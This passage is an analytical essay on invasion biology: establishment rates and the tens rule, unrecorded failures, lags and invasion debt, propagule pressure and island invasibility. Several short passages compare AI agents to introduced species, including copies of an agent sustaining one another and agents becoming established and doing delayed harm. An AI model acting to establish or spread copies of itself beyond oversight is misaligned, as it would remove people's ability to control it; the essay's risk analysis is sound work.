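| Invertebrates | Many regions | Average of steps up to spread | 23% | spread | Jeschke and Pyšek |
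| Plants | Many regions | Average of steps up to spread | 24% | spread | Jeschke and Pyšek |
| Plants | Countries | Established to invasive | 17% | negative impacts | Pfadenhauer and Bradley |
| Plants | Continents | Established to invasive | 25% | negative impacts | Pfadenhauer and Bradley |

The gap between these results and the tens rule grows when the steps are combined. Under the rule, 1 in 100 introduced species passes both steps, while Jeschke and Strayer's rates for vertebrates give 25 in 100. Multiplying their two rates is safer than multiplying most such pairs, because both describe the same set of species and the second applies only to those that passed the first.

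Applying Jeschke and Pyšek's averages twice gives about 6 in 100 for plants and 5 in 100 for invertebrates. These estimates are rougher, since each average mixes different steps and different sets of species. They are five or six times the tens rule's 1%, but only slightly above the 4% that follows from Williamson's upper limit. A forecast based on the tens rule would be moderately wrong for plants, but for mammals it would be 1 invasive species in 100 when the worldwide figure is about 50.

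The idea behind the rule, that most newcomers fail, therefore holds for plants and probably for insects, since roughly three in four plant and invertebrate species fail at each step. It does not hold for vertebrates, about half of which get through each step once people have introduced them. Jeschke and Strayer concluded that the best way to control invasive vertebrates is to introduce fewer species, and Ferreira and colleagues gave the same advice for amphibians and reptiles.

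The proposed 25% and 50% rules fit the data better than the tens rule, but Jeschke and Pyšek acknowledge that they share most of its weaknesses. The new rules also fit some groups badly, since only 14% of introduced crocodiles have established anywhere, compared with 79% of introduced mammals. The rules are useful summaries of past counts, but data on a narrower group, where available, are a better guide to that group.

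AI agents don't belong to any of the biological groups in these data, and rates differ widely between groups. The compound rate from introduction to spread is about ten times as high for mammals as for invertebrates. Anyone who takes a starting probability from these data therefore has to say which group AI agents resemble and why, and that choice will affect the answer more than any refinement of the rates.

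## Unrecorded failures, long delays and the continuing rise in alien species

The success rates that biologists have found for introduced plants and animals contain two opposing errors. Failed introductions often leave no record, which inflates the rates. Many introductions are also recent, and some species that have not yet established will do so later, so the rates can miss eventual successes. The size of both errors varies between groups, so it isn't safe to assume that they cancel out.

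### Failures that leave no record

A failed population is easier to miss than an established one because people can see it only until it dies out. If ten escaped parrots die in their first winter, the only evidence is whatever somebody happened to write down at the time.

In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) tested whether unrecorded failures matter by comparing data on alien birds in those two places with data from an earlier study. They found that missing failures had led to an overestimate of how often birds establish. The estimated share of established birds that became invasive was also too high, because people report invasive species more than others. They argue that the same weakness affects the studies that claim to refute the tens rule. Williamson proposed the rule, so he had a stake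 in the answer, as Jeschke does in the counts that go against it.

In *The Birds of the Hawaiian Islands*, Pyle and Pyle (2009) list species that people released or saw in Hawaii but that never formed a viable wild population, and they call the list "undoubtedly incomplete".

The size of the error depends on how many failures are missing. Take 100 introductions of which 10 establish, so that the true rate is 10%, and assume that every success is on record:

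| Share of failures on record | Failures on record | Apparent rate of establishment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 10% |
| Half | 45 | 18% |
| A third | 30 | 25% |
| A tenth | 9 | 53% |

The last two rates are close to the 25% and 50% that Jeschke and Pyšek proposed in place of the tens rule, so missing records alone could, in principle, make a true rate of 10% look like either figure.

Whether they did so in practice is easier to judge by working backwards. If p is a rate of success, the odds of success are p / (1 − p), and

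true odds = apparent odds × share of failures on record

*Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* reports a worldwide establishment rate of 79% for mammals. If the true rate were 10%, only about 1 in 34 failures would have been recorded. Even if it were 20%, the upper limit of Williamson's range, 14 of every 15 failures would be missing from the record. That is hard to believe for mammals, since people released many of them on purpose as game. For birds, the apparent rate is 50%, so a true rate of 20% would require only three in four failures to be missing, which is plausible for escaped cage birds. The case against the tens rule is therefore stronger for mammals than for birds.

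The bias grows when it affects more than one step. If 1,000 introduced species follow the tens rule exactly, 100 establish and 10 of those spread. Suppose biologists know of all 10 that spread, half of the 90 that established without spreading and a tenth of the 900 that failed. Their records then cover 145 species, of which 55 established and 10 spread. The apparent rates are 38% for establishment and 18% for spread, which gives a combined rate of about 7%, compared with a true rate of 1%.

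Counting each species once reduces the problem of unrecorded failures, because a species that established on one island counts as established even if its failure on another was forgotten. It doesn't help with species that failed everywhere, which may be missing from the records.

Records of successes can be wrong too. *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common* concludes that reports of birds establishing from a few individuals have overstated how often this happens. Such a report could arise if people released birds several times but recorded only the last release. The paper recommends leaving out cases where the number released is unknown or poorly documented.

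### Ornamental plants in Hawaii

The opposite error, from introductions too recent to have succeeded, is clearest in a study of garden plants. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, began with a checklist of 7,866 ornamental species grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. They noted which had naturalised, which of those a Hawaiian conservation project classed as weeds, and which of the weeds the state listed as noxious. They dated each introduction by the year someone first collected the plant in Hawaii. Because the list starts with cultivated plants, the naturalisation rate covers both escape into the wild and establishment there.

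| | All species | Introduced over 80 years earlier | Introduced under 80 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised | 420 (5.3%) | 253 (31%) | 122 (4.4%) |
| Weeds | 141 (1.8%) | 90 (11%) | 42 (1.5%) |
| Noxious | 39 (0.5%) | 22 (3%) | 13 (0.5%) |

The older group contains 815 species. The two age groups don't add up to the total because fewer than half of the species have a date.

The older plants were about seven times as likely as the newer ones to have naturalised, and the share that became weeds differs by about the same factor. Dividing each row by the one above shows where the gap arises:

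| | All species | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivated to naturalised | 5.3% | 31% | 4.4% |
| Naturalised to weed | 34% | 36% | 34% |
| Weed to noxious | 28% | 24% | 31% |

Almost all of the difference between the two age groups is in the rate of naturalisation. About one in three naturalised plants became weeds in either group. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance, because it is based on only 35 noxious species.

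This is a little surprising, since the older naturalised plants have had longer to become weeds. One explanation is that botanists recognise a weed soon after it naturalises. Another is that the worst species naturalise fastest, so the newer group contains few naturalised plants but a high proportion of those are bad. Schmidt and Drake favour the second explanation. They could not test it directly, but they found indirect evidence in that time since introduction predicted naturalisation best and noxious status worst. Given one species that had naturalised and one that had not, a guess based only on time since introduction would identify the naturalised one 82% of the time. The figure was 80% for weeds and 76% for noxious plants.

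The 31% is probably too high as an estimate for all the older plants, because of unrecorded failures. Of the 420 naturalised species, 375 have a date of introduction. About 11% of the dated species naturalised, compared with only 1% of the undated ones. This may be because botanists are more likely to collect a plant that is growing wild. If the undated species have the same mix of ages as the dated ones, and age makes the same sevenfold difference among them, then about 15% of all the older plants naturalised, half the original estimate, and about 2% of the newer ones.

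The comparison also assumes, as Schmidt and Drake state, that the plants of the 1890s and the 1980s were equally likely to naturalise eventually. Either group could have had the better chance. Early settlers may have favoured hardy and useful species, which would make the older group unusually successful. Gardeners have also had more time to plant the older species widely, so the number planted may explain part of the apparent effect of age. But modern nurseries can supply far more plants than a nineteenth-century ship could carry, which would favour the newer group.

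### What the Australian count counted

*The introduced flora of Australia and its weed status* (Randall 2007) lists 26,242 introduced plant species, of which 2,739 (10.4%) have naturalised. It also reports that 5,907 species in Australia have been weeds elsewhere in the world but not yet in Australia.

*Quantifying levels of biological invasion* (Catford, Vesk and colleagues, 2011) cites the same figures but describes the 2,739 as "classified as invasive" and the 5,907 as species predicted to become weeds. Randall made neither claim, and his category for invasive plants is far smaller because he reserves it for those that spread rapidly and generally do serious harm. *Temporal introduction patterns of invasive alien plant species to Australia* (Murray and Phillips, 2012) uses a list of 132 species based on that category, with a few changes. Those 132 species are 0.5% of the introduced plants,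 so the rate a reader would take from Catford and colleagues is about twenty times too high.

Randall calls the 5,907 the plants most likely to become weeds if given the opportunity, but warns that a history as a weed elsewhere does not mean a plant will become one in Australia. If all of them naturalised, and none had done so already, the naturalised share would rise from 10% to 33%. That figure is better read as a rough ceiling for this group than as a forecast.

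The rates at the later steps also depend on how species are labelled. *Weed Categories for Natural and Agricultural Ecosystem Management* puts the number of naturalised plant species in Australia at about 2,700 and classes 798 of them, about 30%, as a major problem. This is close to the third of naturalised plants in Hawaii that became weeds. Under Randall's stricter category, the share is about 5%.

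Both errors affect the Australian rate of naturalisation. Randall included plants that have since disappeared from cultivation, which captures many failures. But researchers and farmers tried out thousands of batches of crop and pasture plants over the past two centuries, and some were never identified to species. Randall considers a final list virtually impossible. The missing plants are presumably mostly failures, so the true rate for all introduced plants should be somewhat below 10.4%. That rate could still rise well above 10.4% over the next century as more of the same plants naturalise.

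### Lag and invasion debt

Biologists call the delay between introduction and a later step a lag. Schmidt and Drake distinguish the delay before a species first spreads from the delay between that first spread and much faster growth. A species can go through both. They estimate the first delay at about 80 years in Hawaii, but they also report that the chance of having naturalised follows an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at around 65 years. They cite estimates of well over 100 years for Brandenburg in Germany and for South Australia. In New Zealand, plants that had established and were spreading had been there for 65 years on average.

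These figures measure how long species have been present, which may be longer than they took to naturalise. A plant that arrived in Hawaii in 1860 may have naturalised by 1880 without anyone noting the year. The figures may also be too low, because gardeners may have grown a plant for years before a botanist first collected it.

A lag can occur even if neither the species nor its surroundings change. Ten plants whose numbers grow by a constant 10% a year become about 1,200 after 50 years and 138,000 after 100, so the species looks rare and harmless for the first half-century. Other lags end because something changes, such as when the climate warms or the population adapts to its new home.

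Lags also vary greatly between species. Roy and colleagues note that the impact of alien trees and marine species can go unrecorded for decades, while the Zika virus, the chytrid fungus and the predatory lionfish spread rapidly and did harm at once. An average lag is therefore a poor guide to the most dangerous cases, some of which have almost no lag.

Where lags are long, past introductions will go on producing new invasions even if people stop introducing species. Biologists call these future invasions an invasion debt, and the Hawaiian data allow a rough estimate of its size. Of the roughly 2,700 newer species with a known date, 122 had naturalised by the end of the period. If 31% eventually do so, the total will be about 840, which leaves a debt of some 700 species. Applying the corrected rate of 15% to all the newer plants, dated and undated, gives a debt of nearly 800. Both estimates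 depend on the newer plants behaving like the older ones, and neither allows for control measures.

Catford and colleagues describe the tens rule as partly an artefact of how long species have been present. The Hawaiian plants support this, because their rate of naturalisation is below 5% or above 30% depending on when people introduced them. Catford and colleagues also point out that most alien species will remain non-invasive even after all the lags have ended. The Hawaiian figures are consistent with this, since more than two-thirds of the older plants had not naturalised after at least 80 years, and 89% were not weeds.

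Lags make it difficult to tell whether a policy has worked. Murray and Phillips found that 51 of their 132 invasive Australian plants arrived between 1840 and 1880, and only three since 1980. They suggest that stricter border controls explain part of the decline, and that many recent arrivals are still in their lag phase. The decline could therefore mean that Australia has largely solved the problem or only postponed it. Counting invasive plants by decade of arrival cannot show which is true, because the count leaves out how many other species arrived in the same decade.

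### A worldwide series of first records

Biologists have also measured how fast established species accumulate around the world. Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide*, compiled 45,813 first records of 16,926 species in 282 countries, islands and other regions. A first record is the year someone first reported a species in a region where it is now established, so a species established in five countries has up to five first records.

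First records of alien species averaged 7.7 a year between 1500 and 1800. The annual number has risen since 1800, slowing only during the two world wars, and it peaked at 585 in 1996. The years 1970 to 2014 account for 37% of all first records.

The timing differs between groups in ways that fit how people move them:

- First records of insects, crustaceans, molluscs and algae, which mostly travel by accident, rose slowly until about 1950 and steeply afterwards. They closely follow the value of the goods that each country imports.
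- Birds and reptiles show a similar but weaker pattern, which may reflect the trade in pets.
- Plants rose steeply in the nineteenth century, when European settlers, botanic gardens and a newly invented portable greenhouse carried them around the world, and have stayed at a high level since.
- Mammals and fish rose until about 1950 and then declined, as people released fewer animals for hunting and fur, and farms lost fewer to escapes.

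In theory, the accumulation of alien species should slow at some point, because most species that could invade have done so or because the receiving regions fill up. If 1,000 species could reach an island and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, about 10 arrive in the first year, but after a century fewer than 4 arrive each year. Seebens and colleagues looked for such a slowdown, which they call saturation, and found none. The number of alien species was still growing in every group, and for most groups the annual number of new records was also growing.

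It can take years for someone to notice an alien species and publish a record of it, so records for the most recent years are always incomplete. The apparent decline after 2000 is therefore not evidence of saturation. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation*, which used the same database, left out all records after 2000 because of this delay.

Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar conclusion from a larger compilation in *Biological invasions: a global assessment of geographic distributions*. They merged seven databases, including the first records, into a list of 37,591 established species in 264 regions, and found that numbers are increasing in all groups and regions, often at an accelerating rate. Mammals are one exception to the acceleration, since the number of new mammal records per year peaked around 1950.

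Roy and colleagues report a projection that the total number of alien species will grow by 36% between 2005 and 2050 if past trends continue. That is about 0.7% a year, and part of the increase has already happened. The 2017 study, however, treats extrapolation as highly uncertain. In its model, the future trend depended heavily on how many potential invaders remain, which nobody knows.

Neither compilation provides a rate of establishment, and nor do the totals for established fish. A tenfold rise in first records could mean that people introduced ten times as many species, that each introduced species became ten times as likely to establish, or some mixture of the two. The close match with imports suggests that growth in introductions accounts for much of the rise. Seebens and colleagues also built a simple model in which the chance of introduction is proportional to the value of imports,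 and it reproduced the steep increase in invertebrates and algae after 1950.

### How much of the rise comes from better searching

More biologists search for alien species now than in 1850, and they have better tools, which certainly explains some of the increase in known species. The 2025 list has more than twice as many species as the 2017 one, mainly because it draws on more databases. It comes with warnings that research effort strongly influences the observed trends, that all lists are probably incomplete, and that records cover very few species of bacteria and other microscopic life.

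Faster detection can also create a temporary surge in first records. Suppose 100 species establish in a country every year and botanists find each of them 30 years later. If better surveys cut the delay to 10 years over two decades, botanists will record 40 years' worth of species in those 20 years. The annual number of first records will double and then fall back to 100, even though the rate of establishment stays the same.

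But a surge of this kind cannot explain a rise that has lasted two centuries and taken the annual number of first records from about 8 to nearly 600. Better searching also does not easily explain why first records of mammals fell after 1950, when biologists were presumably looking at least as hard as before, or why plants rose a century earlier than insects. In New Zealand, new records of plants dropped in the 1990s, and a strict import law came into force there in 1993. One would expect these patterns if the records mostly follow introductions. The rise is therefore probably real for plants and vertebrates, though its exact size is uncertain. For microbes, there are too few records to support any trend.

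Some of the growth in first records also comes from species spreading on their own from one country to the next. To check this, Seebens and colleagues kept only the first record of each species on each continent. The trends were less clear but similar.

### Short records of new technologies

The Hawaiian plants show that a short record proves little when delays are long. Suppose 31% of a group of plants eventually naturalise, but only 4.4% have done so by the age of the newer plants. If a plant in this group hasn't naturalised by that age, the chance that it eventually will is (0.31 − 0.044) / (1 − 0.044), or about 28%, so decades without an escape have lowered the estimate by only three percentage points.

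The same calculation applies to any young technology, using that technology's typical delay instead of the plant's. Two years without harm are strong evidence of safety if harm usually follows release within days, but weak evidence if it usually takes ten years. Nobody knows the typical delay for AI agents. Software can copy itself much faster than a tree can set seed, which suggests a short delay, but an agent might do no damage until people give it wider access years later.

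Delayed harm is also easier to undercount when a technology is growing fast, because most of the systems in use are new. Suppose that developers double the number of systems they release every year for ten years, and that each system has a 10% chance of causing an accident, but never in its first two years. At the end of the ten years, only a quarter of the systems are more than two years old, so just 2.5% of all systems released will have caused an accident. If developers released the same number every year, the figure would be 8%.

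Missing records can instead make the rate too high. News coverage includes accidents but omits most uneventful releases, so a rate calculated from it will be too high, just as a rate calculated from a list of established birds is too high because the list omits failed introductions.

The number of accidents can rise because there are more releases, even if each release is no more dangerous. If 1 release in 100 goes wrong, 100 releases produce about one accident and 10,000 produce about 100. To find out whether the rate has risen, we have to count every release, including those that caused no accident.

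## Number released, and deliberate against accidental introduction

Most rates of establishment count an introduction as one case, whether it consisted of two stowaway beetles or 2,400 toads. But the number of individuals that people release in a place, which biologists call propagule pressure, strongly affects whether a species establishes there. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) write in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* that most published studies that measure propagule pressure find it is the strongest single factor in establishment.

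Propagule pressure has two components, the number of individuals in each release and the number of releases. Releasing a hundred birds at once may not give the same chance of success as releasing ten birds ten times. People who want a species to establish can release more individuals and do so more often, so part of the difference in success between deliberate and accidental introductions may come from propagule pressure alone.

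### The simplest model

Suppose that each individual has the same chance, p, of founding a lasting population, whatever happens to the others. The chance that one individual fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all N fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each individual independently has a 5% chance of founding a population (p = 0.05), a release of 10 has a 40% chance of establishing and a release of 100 has a 99% chance. Each additional individual adds less than the one before. Adding nine individuals to a release of one raises the chance from 5% to 40%, but adding nine to a release of 100 raises it by less than one percentage point.

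The value of p depends on both the species and the place. Where the climate kills every individual, p is zero and no number of them will establish. Blackburn and colleagues name unsuitable locations as a major cause of failure among birds, and large releases cannot overcome it. If only a share s of introductions go to suitable places, the formula becomes

P = s × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

If s is 0.6, the success rate levels off at 60% no matter how many individuals people release. The failure of a large release is therefore no evidence against an effect of numbers, because the site may have been unsuitable.

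### Random extinction and the Allee effect

Small populations can die out by chance even in a suitable place. The National Research Council gives the example of an annual species in which each individual has a 20% chance of surviving to breed. A population that stays at 10 individuals faces an 11% chance each year that all of them die before breeding. With 50 individuals, the chance is below 0.002%.

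This example, like the simple model, assumes that individuals live or die independently. A drought or a hard winter affects all of them at once, so releasing more individuals protects against it less than the formula implies.

The Allee effect is a further difficulty for small populations, in which each individual survives or reproduces less well because there are too few others. The National Research Council's examples include insects that cannot find mates, animals that defend themselves less well in small groups, and inbreeding. If the effect is strong, there is a critical size below which the population shrinks until it dies out. A common way to write this is

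dN/dt = rN × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/K)

The left-hand side is the population's rate of change. N is now its current size, r sets the speed of change, A is the critical size and K is the largest population the place can support. If A is 50 and K is 1,000, a population of 40 shrinks and one of 60 grows. The same equation can describe copies of an AI agent if they need one another to keep running.

A threshold also changes how the chance of establishment depends on the number released. Suppose that each animal has a 5% chance of surviving to breed. If one breeder is enough, as it may be for a pregnant female or a plant that fertilises itself, the simple formula applies. If the population needs at least three breeders, the chances are very different:

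| Number released | One breeder is enough | At least three needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 8% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% |
| 200 | over 99% | over 99% |

Without the threshold, the chance of establishment rises fastest with the first few animals released, so keeping releases to ten animals would still allow establishment four times in ten. With the threshold, the chance is almost flat at first, then climbs steeply and levels off, so the same limit would prevent nearly all establishment.

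### What experiments found

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) is the largest synthesis of evidence on the number released, combining 56 studies of plants and animals. The average effect was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44 between the number released and success, which means that the number released accounts for roughly a fifth (0.44 squared) of the variation in outcomes. The effect was weaker in plants than in animals. It did not differ detectably between experiments and historical records, or between field plots and worldwide surveys, and there was no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

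Experiments are the best test, because the researcher decides how many individuals to release and where. Eleven of the studies were experiments with usable raw data, and in these the odds of establishment rose about elevenfold (95% interval 7 to 18.5) for each tenfold increase in the number released. If 10 animals have a 20% chance of establishing, or odds of 0.25, then 100 animals have odds of about 2.8, or a chance of about 74%. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 individuals, and Cassey and colleagues conclude that border controls need to keep releases in single figures to give some confidence that a species will not establish.

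The eleven experiments behind that advice covered only invertebrates and vertebrates, and the critical number must vary between species. In a field experiment, Memmott, Craze and colleagues released psyllids, small sap-sucking insects meant to control a weed, at 55 sites along a 135 km line in New Zealand. They made ten releases each of 2, 4, 10, 30 and 90 insects, and five of 270. Six years later, psyllids were present at 22 sites. Larger releases were more likely to succeed, but some releases of only two or four insects also succeeded, which suggests that this species does not have a high critical number.

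The number of psyllids released mattered only in their first year in the field. Colonies that survived that year then did about as well whether they had begun with 4 insects or 270.

### One large release or several small ones

Several small releases spread the risk of a bad year. Suppose that a hard winter wipes out a new colony 30% of the time, and that each individual otherwise has a 5% chance of founding a population. A single release of 100 has about a 70% chance of establishing. If five groups of 20 are released in different years, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. But if a colony needs at least 50 individuals to survive, and each release dies out before the next arrives, all five small releases fail, while the large one still has about a 70% chance.

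The National Research Council reports that Grevstad found the same pattern in simulations. One large release did best when there was an Allee effect and conditions were fairly constant, while many small releases did best when conditions varied greatly.

Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, tested whether the number of batches affects survival when the total number of animals released is the same. They gave each of 842 laboratory populations of flour beetles 20 beetles in total, in one, two, four or five batches, with one batch per generation. The food was almost pure corn flour, on which the beetles increased only about 1.2-fold per generation, compared with more than threefold on their usual diet. By the seventh generation, about 98% of the populations given five batches were alive, compared with about 80% of those given one or two.

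Later batches restarted populations that had died out. Of the 602 populations that received more than one batch, 104 went extinct at least once before new beetles arrived, and one went extinct three times.

The comparison at the seventh generation favours repeated releases, however, because populations founded by a single batch had had longer to die out. When Koontz and colleagues compared populations three generations after their last batch, they could not distinguish those founded by five batches from those founded by one. The beetle experiment therefore shows that continued arrivals keep a population going, but it is weak evidence that splitting a fixed number of individuals into several batches improves the population's long-term prospects. Koontz and colleagues also cite an experiment on a small, shrimp-like freshwater animal in which a single large release did better than several small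 ones.

In border control, the total number of individuals introduced usually isn't fixed. Another stowaway raises both that total and the number of introductions, and it can save a population that was about to die out.

### The dispute over introduced birds

Much of the historical evidence comes from birds, because people often recorded how many they released. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, re-examined 832 of these records and disputed that numbers are the main cause of success. Grouped more coarsely, their counts give the following rates:

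| Birds released | Introductions | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 227 | 28% |
| 11 to 100 | 308 | 34% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 202 | 51% |
| Over 1,000 | 95 | 40% |

This pattern is much weaker than in the experiments, and it reverses among the largest releases. Moulton and Cropper found no significant trend among releases of 2 to 10 birds, or across all the records grouped into 38 size classes.

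They also argue that any correlation could be misleading, for two reasons. The first is that people chose which species to release. Game birds make up about half the records, and five game bird species account for 280 records. If people released some kinds of bird in larger numbers, and those kinds also differed in how well they survived, the number released could appear to affect survival when the difference was due to the species. Clout (2010) gives a possible case in *Invaders on the Wing*. British settlers took common British birds to New Zealand in larger numbers than rare ones, and a bird that is common at home may also be good at living elsewhere.

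The other reason is that hunters and game managers often added birds to populations that had already established. The database lists over four million common pheasants under a single entry, far more than were needed to start a population. The total is large partly because the species succeeded, which reverses cause and effect.

Blackburn and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2018 synthesis, replied with a re-analysis of the same 832 records. They pointed out that releases of 2 to 10 birds cover only the low end of the curve, where every release is likely to have a poor chance of establishing. The original analysis also did not correctly account for the sizes of the 38 classes, which ranged from 4 to 227 records. With a suitable method, the relationship was highly significant even in the grouped data.

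They then tested the objection about species and place directly, by comparing birds within the same order, family and location. If those differences had created the effect, it should have shrunk. Instead it grew:

| Analysis of the 832 records | Increase in the odds of success for ten times as many birds |
|---|---|
| No allowance for species or place | 1.4 times |
| Allowing for order, family and location | 2.6 times |
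| The same, without game birds | 3.4 times |

The last row adjusts only for family and location. Game birds explain much of the increase. People released them in large numbers, but they established less often than other birds for a given number released, so the raw figures understate the effect of number released. Game birds may also explain why success fell among the largest releases.

Blackburn and colleagues cite their earlier finding that success did not consistently lead people to release more birds. The number released also predicted success among birds that people had released only once, so later releases cannot explain the link.

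The reply is convincing that an effect exists, but less convincing about its size. Allowing for family does not remove differences between species in the same family, so Clout's common British birds could still inflate the result. The synthesis of 56 studies also found smaller effects where researchers had allowed for other factors, the opposite of what happened with the birds. Even after the corrections, the odds of establishment among birds rise 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in the number released, compared with elevenfold in experiments. One likely reason is that experimenters put animals where they can live, while many historical releases were in unsuitable places.

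Moulton and Cropper are right that the number released leaves most of the variation in success unexplained. In the re-analysis, it accounted for about 12% of that variation, while number, kind of bird and location together accounted for 48%. The kind of animal also matters. Forsyth and Duncan (2001) found that hoofed mammals introduced to New Zealand were much more likely to succeed than birds introduced there in the same numbers.

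### Deliberate releases and accidental arrivals

Biological control agents have the most complete record of any deliberately released group, because the people who release them usually want to know the result. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) analysed a catalogue of 1,555 releases against weeds in 90 countries. About 63% of the releases led to establishment, and 71% of the 468 species established at least once. The rate per release is close to the older figure of 61% for weed agents, which came from a much smaller count.

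The rates for other groups are lower, though they do not all start from the same step:

| Group | How it reached the wild | Established |
|---|---|---|
| Agents against weeds | deliberate release | 63% of releases |
| Insects chosen for biological control | deliberate release | about 33% |
| Introduced insects in general | mostly accident | about 10% (estimate) |
| Cage birds in Taiwan | escape from captivity | 13% of imported species |
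| Ornamental plants in Hawaii | escape from cultivation | 5% of cultivated species |

The National Research Council's figures of 33% and 10% are the most comparable, because both are for insects. But the 10% is an estimate not based on a count, and it may just repeat the tens rule. Failed stowaways seldom leave a record, so the true rate for accidental arrivals could be far lower. The gap is therefore probably real and may be much wider than threefold.

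Cage birds and garden plants combine the two kinds of introduction. People import them on purpose, but usually do not intend them to live in the wild. That intention has little effect on whether an escaped bird survives. Of the 283 bird species that people brought to Taiwan, 95 escaped and 36 bred. The 13% in the table is generous because *Contrasting determinants* counts a species as established after a single record of young leaving the nest, which does not show that the population will last.

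Even deliberate releases can fail. Moulton and Cropper report that 13 of 17 game bird species failed to establish every time people released them in the continental United States, although 10 of those 13 established elsewhere.

### Why deliberate releases do better

Deliberate releases can have four advantages over accidental arrivals, and a species may have some of them without the others.

- Choice. A biologist who wants to control a weed looks for an insect that feeds on it, so the insect's food is already abundant at the release site. Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024), in *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds*, note that earlier assessments had linked better control to the agent's taxonomic group and way of feeding, and to the weed's life history. A stowaway gets wherever the ship is going.
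- Numbers. A breeding programme can supply hundreds or thousands of individuals, enough to pass most thresholds, while a crate may hold a handful.
- Repetition. An agency can try again after a failure, in another season or at another site. *Optimal release strategies for biological control agents* treats this as a planning problem, and uses a mathematical model to work out how many releases to make, and of what size, from a limited stock.
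- Aftercare. People may shelter, feed or breed the newcomers until they can survive alone, as the Queensland entomologists did with their toads.

Only aftercare can make a failed introduction look successful, since a pheasant population that gamekeepers top up every year may not have established.

The effects of these advantages multiply. Take an invented case in which a fifth of accidental arrivals reach a suitable place, each arrival consists of five individuals, and each individual in a suitable place has a 5% chance of founding a population:

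| Introduction | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|
| Accidental arrival | 5% |
| Same number, but 80% reach a suitable place | 18% |
| Same places, but 100 individuals | 20% |
| Both changes | 80% |

Aftercare that doubled each individual's chance would by itself raise the accidental arrival's chance of establishment from 5% to only 8%. Its effect depends heavily on the other conditions, and it would add almost nothing to the chance for a release of 100 individuals in a suitable place.

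The 63% establishment rate for weed agents reflects the combined effect of their advantages. The agencies usually provided several of these at once, so we can't tell from the rate how much each one contributed. Establishment rates also differ among deliberate releases, and insects released against other insects establish only about half as often as weed agents.

### Establishment and harm are separate rates

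An introduced species is more likely to establish if it is released in large numbers and given aftercare, but it will not necessarily do more harm once established. The damage an established insect does depends mainly on what it eats and how far it spreads, and the size of the original release has little bearing on its diet. The New Zealand psyllids support this at least for survival, which release size no longer affected after a year.

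Biological control also suggests that the rate of establishment and the rate of strong effects after establishment can vary independently. Among established weed agents whose effects biologists could assess, 24% did heavy damage to the target weed, according to Schwarzländer and colleagues. For agents against insect pests, Seehausen (2021) cites a success rate of about 10%. If about a third of those agents establish, about 30% of the established ones control their target. So weed agents establish roughly twice as often as agents against insects, but are no more likely to have a strong effect once established. The comparison is rough, because heavy damage to a weed and successful control of a pest are different measures.

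People wanted these effects, and unwanted effects can be far rarer. Fewer than 1% of the agents released to control weeds are known to have reduced populations of other plants.

The choice of species can raise or lower the rate of harm from deliberate introductions. Suppose that 10% of accidental arrivals establish and 10% of those do harm, so 1 arrival in 100 is harmful. If deliberate release raises establishment to 60% and changes nothing else, 6 in 100 are harmful. If the people releasing the species also select ones with narrow diets, and only 1% of those that establish do harm, the rate falls to 0.6 in 100, below the rate for accidental arrivals. The Queensland growers chose a predator that would eat almost anything and helped it establish.

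Developers also release most AI agents on purpose, often in many copies and with continuing support. A low establishment rate for species introduced by accident would therefore be a poor guide to how often AI agents become established. The high rate for biological control agents does not show how harmful an established AI agent would be.

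## Which places are easily invaded: islands, disturbed land and monocultures

Some places are far more open to invasion than others, so the same release can succeed in one place and fail in another. Biologists call this openness invasibility, which Catford and colleagues define as the vulnerability of a habitat and its community of species to invasion. To measure it, a biologist would introduce the same species in the same numbers to several places and compare how many survive.

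Counting the alien species already in a place is much easier than measuring how easily it is invaded, but the count also depends on how many species arrived. Suppose that 200 alien species reach a busy port and 20 establish, while 20 reach a remote valley and 8 establish. The port has more than twice as many alien species, but its establishment rate is 10% and the valley's is 40%. Catford and colleagues call the number of alien species present the level of invasion, and point out that biologists have rarely measured invasibility itself, probably because they would need to know which species arrived and in what numbers.

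Vila et al. (2008) sowed three alien plants in coastal dunes, shrublands and abandoned fields at more than 200 sites on six Mediterranean islands, then recorded the percentage of plots with at least one seedling. They noted that few experiments of this kind existed. A difference between dunes and fields in such an experiment can't come from a difference in the number of seeds, although the presence of seedlings doesn't show that a population will establish.

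Most of the evidence on islands, disturbed land and monocultures comes from historical records, which are harder to interpret.

### Are islands easier to enter?

The island susceptibility hypothesis is that alien species are more likely to establish and to have major ecological impacts on islands than on continents. The evidence is much better for the claim about impacts than for the claim about establishment.

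The hypothesis that introduced species establish more easily on islands has weak support for birds, and there is almost no evidence either way for plants and insects. Jeschke and colleagues found that only one of nine tests (11%) supported it. Seven of the nine concerned land vertebrates, six of them birds. There are still good reasons to expect easier establishment on islands. Few species reach a remote island unaided, so the residents may leave some food or space unused, and large predators, grazing animals and diseases are often missing.

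Studies of individual groups give more support to the idea that islands are easily invaded. Ferreira and colleagues found that introduced reptiles established more often on islands than on continents. *Establishment success of introduced amphibians* reports the same for amphibians, even after allowing for propagule pressure and how long ago people introduced them. These adjustments make the amphibian result stronger evidence than a raw comparison, because islands could otherwise seem easier to invade only because they received larger or earlier releases.

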